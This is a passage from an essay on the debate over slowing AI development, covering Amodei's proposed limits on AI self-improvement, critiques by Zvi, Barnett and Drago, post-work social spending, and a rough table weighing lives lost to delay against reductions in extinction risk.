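In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. He proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its attempt to lead the industry also makes others race.

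The steps taken in 2026 therefore brought only short delays. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence in 2025. None of these steps was a moratorium, and the delays may not have slowed overall progress, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

All of this is consistent with the founders' thesis, but a few months of evidence were unlikely to refute it. The thesis would be harder to defend if a country or company kept a binding limit even after a rival moved ahead.

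### How much speed is worth

The founders argue that automation should be hastened because people will die if it is delayed. They expect full automation to bring cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people, and perhaps to end chronic pain. In a forum comment, Barnett wrote that these benefits justify going ahead even if a pause would slightly lower the risk of a violent takeover.

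In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues also expect automation to free adults from work as it freed children. Machines made families rich enough to stop sending children to work, and the children went to school and played instead. As countries grew richer, public social spending rose from less than 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. They cite Qatar, where citizens make up about 6 percent of the workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month.

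Drago answers that many other oil states have treated their people badly. He also quotes Barnett's earlier warning that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. The growth of social spending is encouraging, but it happened mostly in countries that needed their citizens' work and taxes.

People who favor some delay acknowledge that it causes harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Keller worries about people who will die because unions delay self-driving cars, and does not want the US to stop AI progress unilaterally. But Keller argues that moving faster gives society less time to prepare and increases every risk of the transition.

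A rough calculation shows how large the benefit of a delay would have to be. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8 billion. Suppose a one-year delay postpones all of AI's medical benefits by a year:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.4 points |
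| 90% | 54 million | 0.7 points |

If the risk of extinction were 5 percent, a one-year delay in the middle row would have to remove about a thirteenth of that risk to be worthwhile. A 25-year delay would have to lower it by about 9 percentage points, which is impossible. The calculation counts only people alive today and leaves out poverty, loss of freedom and future generations. It suggests that a short delay could be worthwhile even at a fairly low risk, but only if people used the time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks they would, while Barnett doubts that a pause would reduce the risk meaningfully, and neither has evidence of how large the effect would be.

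The harm from a slowdown also depends on what is slowed. A general slowdown would delay cures, but a limit on AI improving itself would do less harm if the broad-automation view is right, because most of AI's value would still come from automating ordinary work. Proponents of faster automation who believe such a limit would do great harm would have to give self-improvement more importance than they have so far.
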